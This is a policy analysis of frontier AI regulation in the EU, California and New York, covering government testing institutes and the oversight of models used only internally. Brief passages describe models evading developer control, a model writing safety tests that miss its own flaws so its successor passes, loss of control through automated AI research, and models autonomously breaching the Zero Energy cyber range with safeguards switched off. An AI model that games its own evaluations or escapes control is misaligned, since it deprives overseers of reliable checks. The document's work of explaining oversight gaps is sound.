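Detailed files are useful only if someone has time to read them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following developments in frontier AI.

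### A code for models, not systems

The Code's second recital limits it to model providers, but people rarely use a model on its own. The company that builds a chatbot, coding assistant or agent decides which tools and passwords the model gets and how often a person checks its work. The Code puts no duties on that company unless it also provides the model.

The model's maker has to anticipate these choices. Under the same recital, signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. If a signatory runs products built on its own model, it must monitor the model in those products. Heron's maker would have to monitor Heron in its own chatbot, but it can't directly observe what the hosting company's agent does overnight.

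The Act also requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, covering intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements. The hosting company could learn what Heron was designed for from this documentation. But Heron's maker wrote it for the June version, and the hosting company is running the security firm's version.

The Code's drafters seem to have left this gap because their mandate was to explain only some of the Act's duties on models, and they relied on the Act's separate rules to cover systems. Those rules depend mostly on what a system is for, with heavier duties for uses such as hiring or policing, rather than on how capable its model is. A very capable agent with an unlisted purpose can therefore be subject to few duties beyond those on its model, even though both sets of rules work as intended.

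### California and New York

Both state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk. According to the text archived by AGORA, SB 53 defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. RAISE uses the same definition.

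If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a hospital network, the attack has meaningful human oversight and so seems to fall outside the definition's wording on cyberattacks. The Code covers this case because it counts making attacks easier for malicious people as a cyber risk. Neither state law covers large-scale manipulation unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

A large developer's published framework must cover ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it can make the change before explaining it. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved,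 though it does not have to use any.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This may turn out to be one of the law's stronger provisions, because it covers everything a developer says about these risks, not just the documents the law requires.

Outsiders often can't tell whether such a statement is false, so the law's whistleblower protections help. Developers must not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and, in most cases, share the reports with directors every quarter. CSIS notes that RAISE has no such protections. In Europe, the Code's drafters named whistleblower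 protection as a gap in the law and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

RAISE was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The governor signed the act that December, but an amending law then repealed its main article, replaced it with text close to California's and postponed its start. The amendment removed the ban on dangerous releases, which was the provision closest to Measure 4.2. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result for harmonising with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork.

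New York's law, in the State Senate's text, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules and charge its running costs to the developers, so it may become more like a regulator than anything in SB 53.

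Large developers may not build, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with this office. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts and contains nothing about safety, though the filing requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which would cost Heron's maker $365,000 over a year.

Officials in both states are preparing to use these laws. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

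*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September over incidents involving its models. California sued in November, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 leaves older legal remedies in place, so a case like this can also rely on them.

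The main objection to both laws is that a developer can comply with them and still release a dangerous model, provided it follows its own framework and describes the risks honestly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, since Measure 4.2 of the EU Code also avoids detailed technical rules and still requires a company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

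### Could Washington override the states?

SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and the US Constitution would require the same of RAISE. Congress has not yet passed such a law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. But a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

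Two drafts followed in Congress, and their effects would differ greatly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 and RAISE closely fit that description. In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

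The Senate draft was stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither California nor New York has a comparable power to block models. Federal preemption could therefore provide less protection than the states do now, or considerably more, depending on which draft prevails.

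Supporters of preemption worry about companies facing 50 different sets of rules. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes this burden, particularly on start-ups, as a central claim of the president's order. The concern has less force for frontier models than for AI laws in general, because California and New York use nearly the same definitions and place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But the rules are starting to diverge, because an Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 will require outside evaluation.

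The November midterm elections have not settled the matter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thought the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. For now, Heron's maker should plan to comply with both state laws.

### Who is covered?

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE |
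|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add smaller models. | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | No minimum. Smaller companies can give less detail. | Most duties apply above $500 million a year. | Most duties apply above $500 million a year. |
| Link to the place | The model is available in the EU. | None set out in the act | Someone develops, releases or operates the model at least partly in New York. |
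| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Compute, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce the same abilities with less training, and a small model can learn from a large one. If a company made a compact copy of Heron using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California and New York have no such power, so the copy would fall outside both laws however capable it was.

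The European threshold could also catch too many models. The experts who drafted the Code cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability. If it does neither, a small staff will have to spread its attention across many models that are no longer near the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

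The revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model as capable as Heron and still fall below the $500 million threshold. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it would not need a safety framework. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers. This exemption makes sense for small companies far behind the frontier, but much less for well-funded ones at the frontier.

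A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A company outside the Code must still assess its models and keep documentation. The practical difference is that it has not promised a Model Report by the release date, so the AI Office may have to request information that a signatory would send unprompted.

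The Act still applies to a model whose weights have been published. Providers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Code doesn't require a company to secure weights it has published, or the weights of any model less capable than one that people can already download. Securing weights that anyone can copy would achieve little, but the second exemption means that one company's decision to publish can lower the security required of its competitors.

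A company can avoid the Act's model duties by keeping its model out of the EU. The Commission interprets availability broadly, to include access through an app or a cloud service, and it also counts some internal uses that affect people in the EU. Even so, a model that only Americans can use could help someone attack a European hospital without the AI Office receiving a report on the model. US policy could also keep a model out of the EU. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to anyone who was not a US citizen. A similar order before a new model's release could leave the AI Office with little information about it.

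The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. The exclusion covers only systems, and only when their purposes are exclusively of this kind. If Heron were on sale to the public, its maker would keep its duties for the model even if an army also used it. But a version that the company built and supplied only to a defence ministry would very probably fall outside the Act, and the AI Office would have no say over which safeguards the company had removed for that customer.

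Both state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A Californian developer with a Pentagon contract still needs a framework for its models, but the framework does not have to cover the Pentagon's lawful use of them.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission exercises the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026 mainly through the AI Office. If a provider's answers to a demand for information are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules or refuses to provide information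 or access to its model.

Heron's maker has revenue of $2 billion, so the largest European fine it could face would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Neither fine is likely to ruin the company. A recall would probably hurt more, because the company would lose its European customers for as long as the recall lasted.

Providers have longer to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, with a deadline of 2 August 2027. The delay may hardly matter for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, since the provider may well have replaced it by then. It matters more for models that people can download. A provider might assess such a model in the summer of 2027, find a serious risk and withdraw it, but thousands of copies could remain in use on computers that neither the provider nor the Commission controls.

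## What do government institutes test, and who relies on the results?

Regulators in Brussels, California and New York mostly read what companies report, while two government institutes, one British and one American, test frontier models themselves. The institutes' results are some of the best independent evidence of what these models can do, and companies, security agencies and regulators all have reasons to rely on them. But neither institute decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

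### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can test a model before release only if the model's developer gives it access.

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and the next left after a few months.

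The centre has no statute of its own, which makes it easier for an administration to rearrange. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials, and by November, ABC News reported, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do little for outsiders if the centre couldn't publish unwelcome results.

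CAISI's agreements with companies give it good access to their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government can test their models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement lists "voluntary product improvements" as one of the aims and mentions no power to hold a model back.

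President Trump's order of June 2026 added a separate process for cyber risk. Security agencies set a classified threshold, and the government asks developers of models that cross it for up to 30 days of access before the first release to "trusted partners". An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes.

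The administration finished designing its voluntary cyber tests in August. A White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still not public in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

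### Can either government delay a release?

AISI can delay a model's release only by persuading the company to wait. The US government's power to delay one is less clear. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the June order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Ten days after the president signed it, however, the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to close Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The company therefore needed a licence even to give access to its own foreign employees in the United States.

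That power belongs to the Commerce Department, not to its testing centre, and the department aimed the letter at one company. But the power makes testing less voluntary in practice, because a developer that refuses a test knows that the same department can restrict its model by other means. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the federal government already has a say over releases, under criteria that the public can't read.

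### Which risks, and what the public learns

Both institutes concentrate on severe misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. AISI also studies loss of control and the strength of companies' safeguards. The American centre looks for risks to national security and compares American models with foreign ones.

The two differ most in what they publish. Administration officials told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. The Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, published a letter to the White House about the reports. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why the centre had reportedly also removed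 documentation about its agreements with companies.

The centre still publishes work on methods. In October, Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore learn how the centre thinks developers should test models, but not how models performed in the centre's own tests.

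Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help attackers. But short findings can be useful without giving much away. Khanna quotes a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which the two institutes found that the model's guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber ...". A company choosing a model for its own software could act on that finding, and an attacker would learn little more from it than from a few minutes of using the model.

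### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a much harder range.

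AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted path and followed many of the usual best practices for defence, so the models had to discover a route that its builders had missed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

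| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

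Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, because a refusal would have hidden what the model could do. It also approximates the situation of a thief who has stolen the weights and removed the safeguards. The setup error is more of a problem, because a head start may help a lot in a network with no planted weakness. The error affects the comparison between models less, provided all three had the same head start.

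Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would manage that less than one time in twenty. But this calculation applies only to the Zero Energy range under the same conditions. The result could be very different on another company's network, and repeating the test on the same range wouldn't show whether it was.

The absence of defenders matters at least as much. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for developers, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on short network-attack challenges, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges, the two scored 52% and 51%. If those challenges fairly measure how well a model avoids detection, Astra is better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden. An alert security team might therefore stop some attacks that succeeded on Zero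 Energy, though it would have to notice them within hours.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI saw the same model compromise a hardened network in every run that finished. These findings are compatible because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But a regulator who read only one would have a misleading picture of the model.

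*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", which is their main limit. CyberScoop reported that AISI made a similar point about a July test in which a model targeted a real software project. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the GPT-6.2 Astra test therefore doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

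For the safeguards, the public has OpenAI's own account. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as much harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its limits, than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. That evidence may be good, but Zero Energy neither supports nor weakens it.

A failed range test would have been even harder to interpret. When Mythos Preview failed a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its performance on the ranges was also still improving when it reached the computing limit. If Heron had failed on Zero Energy in early 2027, its maker could fairly have said that it failed under those conditions, but not that it couldn't break into such a network.

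### Outside evaluators under the Code

Government institutes test the models they choose and can get access to. The Code goes further by making outside testing a normal part of the assessment before release. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions do not exclude government institutes.

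The evaluators must also get enough access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. According to Constantin, AISI spent only four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, although it had already built the range. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to pass their test.

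One of the two exemptions lets a signatory proceed without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while few people can do the work, but the company runs the search itself and benefits if the search fails.

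The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model will probably matter more, because companies often release cheaper or slightly altered versions of their models. Appendix 2 sets out how to judge similarity. Besides a model that predates the Code, the safe reference model can be one that has since gone through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

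- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On up-to-date but quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

Suppose Heron's maker develops a cheaper version, Heron Mini, which scores 53% on the simulated attacks where Heron scored 54%. The maker could skip outside cyber testing for Mini if nothing else relevant had changed. If it also let Mini operate a computer by itself for days, the similar score would not be enough, because that ability could make an attack easier. Mini might still be exempt from outside testing for manipulation, since the two models are compared separately on each risk.

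The exemption's weak point is its reliance on quick benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only six percentage points apart on Irregular's network challenges, yet one never solved Zero Energy and the other always did when its run finished. A test on which both models score near the top can't show how far apart they are on harder work. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the comparison to hold on all relevant benchmarks. The gap was wider on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, at 85% against 100%. The exemption would probably have failed there, but only if the company had chosen to run such a benchmark.

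The AI Office can check the choice afterwards. The signatory must include any available reports from the outside evaluators in its Model Report, or explain there why it used no outside evaluators. It doesn't have to agree with the reports it includes.

### Who says that the risk is acceptable?

Companies use the institutes' work as evidence in system cards, the technical documents they publish with their models. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that both institutes had received early access and tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities as well as its safeguards. Such a card usefully shows that outsiders examined the model, but the company chooses how much of their findings to repeat. The American centre no longer publishes its results, so readers are less able to compare the card with the original findings.

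Government test results can also provide a check on a company's own risk rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber when it launched the model in November, and about two weeks later AISI announced that its results supported the rating. This check is valuable because a company has a commercial reason to understate its model's danger. But the rating concerns how dangerous the model could be without safeguards. Releasing a Critical model also requires a judgement that the safeguards are good enough, and the Zero Energy test didn't examine that judgement.

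*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the NCSC quickly responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That was sensible advice however well OpenAI's safeguards work, because other developers may soon have models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. It also put the work on possible victims, who had no say in the release.

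European regulators have a formal route for using such findings. Under the Code, signatories are to consider relevant information when they identify systemic risks, including information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel and other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. A finding about OpenAI's model could therefore prompt Heron's maker to ask whether Heron can do the same. The finding would then be one input into the company's own assessment.

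The institutes have never offered to decide whether a system is safe to release. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute did not aim to designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The American agreements are likewise meant to inform the government and encourage improvements. This restraint is sensible because an institute that tests a few abilities for a few days can't vouch for everything a model might do, and government approval could make customers careless.

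Only the company must state that the overall risk is acceptable. Neither the Code nor the state laws require anyone else to agree before release. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low comes closest to an independent verdict, but it covered only particular kinds of risk and relied on material from Anthropic.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety in the United States, where one federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that every manufacturer must meet. The American centre runs similar tests on AI models, but it no longer publishes the results and can't set binding standards.

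The White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the auditors have to confirm only that a company followed its own procedure, the judgement about risk would stay with the company, as it would under Anthropic's planned yearly reviews.

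## Who checks a model that is used only inside the company?

Government institutes and outside evaluators often see a model only shortly before its release, when the company's own staff may already have used it for months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Heron's maker will use Heron internally for about three months, from March to June. Some models are never released, so most of the deadlines, which depend on a release date, never take effect.

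### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Strangers are less likely to misuse a model that is used only inside the company that built it. The company knows who its users are, can log what they do and can switch the model off. But Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use increases other risks.

A model used only inside the company often has fewer safeguards. Companies do some of their research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals make a model less useful to researchers. An internal model may also have far more access than a customer's chatbot, which can't change the company's servers. An internal research agent may read private code, write new code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees can sometimes rewrite its standing instructions, so a malicious or careless employee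 could give it a harmful goal.

An unreleased model is also worth stealing, particularly if it is better than anything on sale. Isolated networks, tight access controls and monitoring of insiders would help protect it, but they cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to delay them.

The most distinctive risk comes from using a model to build the next one. Suppose Heron writes safety tests that miss the kinds of mistakes Heron itself makes. Its successor could learn the same mistakes and pass the tests, and nobody outside the company would have examined either model. Pistillo cites researchers who fear that once models play a big part in training their successors, capabilities could grow explosively and people could lose the ability to understand or control the result. That risk is much harder to assess than theft or a rogue employee. Kwon and Casper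 make the simpler point that internal use shapes which models the public gets next, which doesn't depend on whether that fear is right.

Models already do a large part of this work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful, but generous ratings are unlikely to explain such a steep rise. OpenAI's published goal is a "true automated AI researcher"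 by March 2028.

### Four legal texts and three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared four legal texts as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act together with its Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. For each text, they asked whether it covers internal use, whether its assessments keep up with a changing system, and what a regulator can find out. They studied only the wording, not how companies or officials apply it.

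| Text | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company reassess? | What can regulators see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt. | When the model's capabilities change materially, in the provider's own judgement. | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A detailed Model Report only at market placement. |
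| SB 53 | Yes, but the law doesn't define "extensive" use. | Summaries every quarter and a yearly review of the framework. No definition of the changes that call for an earlier update. | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 15 days, and whistleblowers' reports. No register of developers. |
| RAISE | Yes, with the same undefined term, and only with a link to New York. | The same as SB 53. | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers but not of their internal models. No whistleblower protection. |
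| AIREA (bill) | Developers must take part in evaluations, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release. | Yearly updates to Congress. The bill treats deployment as a single event. | Code, data and weights on request, if officials already know whom to ask. |

Unclear scope is the most basic of the three gaps. AIREA, for example, would require a developer to hand over its code and weights when the government asks. But it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deployment could not apply to a model used only inside the company.

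The gap in timing arises because an internal model has no fixed versions. A company usually keeps a product stable between releases because customers dislike surprises, but it can change an internal model every day. Heron's maker might assess Heron in early March, train it on the company's code later that month, connect it to two other models in April and let it start training runs in May. If each change looks minor under the company's own criteria, none triggers a new assessment, even though Heron in May can do things that nobody considered in March.

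The lack of information may be the hardest gap to close, because it hides the other two. Regulators hear about a released model from users, journalists, researchers and competitors, but before release they hear mainly from the company. To show that a law applies, officials may need to know how much computing power went into a model and what the company uses it for, but they may have no right to ask until they have shown that it does.

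The table records whether each gap exists but not its size. It counts both a quarterly summary with too little detail and a bill with no means of enforcement as gaps, though the summary is much better. Kwon and Casper's finding for the EU relies heavily on Pistillo's memo, so it is less independent than it looks.

### Does the AI Act reach a model that nobody sells?

Heron is a fairly easy case for the EU as long as its maker plans to sell it there. The Code covers the whole life of such a model, and Measure 4.2 applies to using a model as well as releasing it. The case becomes harder if the company decides in May to use Heron only internally.

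Pistillo, who works at the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that the Act would generally still apply. The argument starts with providers that put an AI system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If the company gives engineers in a Munich office a version of Heron with coding tools, it has supplied a system for its own use. The engineers' employer would also be a "deployer", which the Act defines as anyone using an AI system under their own authority.

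The Act's scope clause mentions models only when a provider places them on the market, not when it puts them into service. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model without tools is of limited use for research, so most models in serious internal use would come under the Act this way.

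The exemption in Article 2(8) covers research and testing before a system goes into service, so it would not apply once engineers rely on Heron. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider has both built and put to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. Recital 25 supports that reading, since it keeps other systems used for research within the Act and treats product-oriented research separately. Heron's maker built a general-purpose model to sell, so science was not its sole purpose.

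But the Act does not say where science ends and product development begins. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include trials in full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be science, while using Heron to improve the training of its successor would be product development.

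The analogy is stronger when it compares purpose than when it compares scale. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research as scientific without mentioning size. Even purpose can be hard to determine, because a new learning method may begin as a scientific idea and end up in the company's next product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission may interpret scientific research differently.

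In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos takes the opposite view of the Act's scope. He says the Act regulates only models on the EU market, so the Code doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses exclusively for internal AI research. He calls this "a crucial gap" in protection against loss of control.

The Act's wording supports this reading. Besides the scope clause, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would produce an odd law, one that covered internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. That is a good argument about what the law should do, but it is less convincing as evidence of what the drafters wrote.

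Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not "essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception holds even when the provider has built the model into a system.

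In its published answers on the guidelines, the European Commission counts using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act therefore very probably applies if Heron keeps the company's public chatbot running. If Heron only designs experiments for a successor, the company can argue that no customer depends on the work. The Commission could answer that the successor is the next product and that the engineers can no longer build it without Heron, an argument that becomes stronger as models do more of the research.

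Papadatos's reading is therefore too broad for models that help run a product. Pistillo's is weakest for models that only do research, the models both of them worry about most.

Where the model is used may matter even more. Heron's engineers work in California, and if nobody in the EU uses Heron, the company has not supplied it for its own use "in the Union". The Act also applies to foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, for instance if the company sends Heron's research results to staff in Munich. A company could avoid this by keeping the results outside the EU. It is far from clear whether selling the successor in the EU would count as using Heron's output there.

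### What the Code would add

The Code treats internal use as a source of risk. Its glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

When the report is due depends on whether building Heron into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. If it does, the report was due in March. Otherwise, if Heron reaches the market in June, the AI Office learns only then what the engineers have been doing since March. Kwon and Casper accept the argument that internal integration usually counts, but they also write that for internal-only systems regulators mainly receive the general framework. These claims conflict unless the Code uses "market placement" more narrowly than the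 Act does, and the AI Office would help companies by clarifying whether it does.

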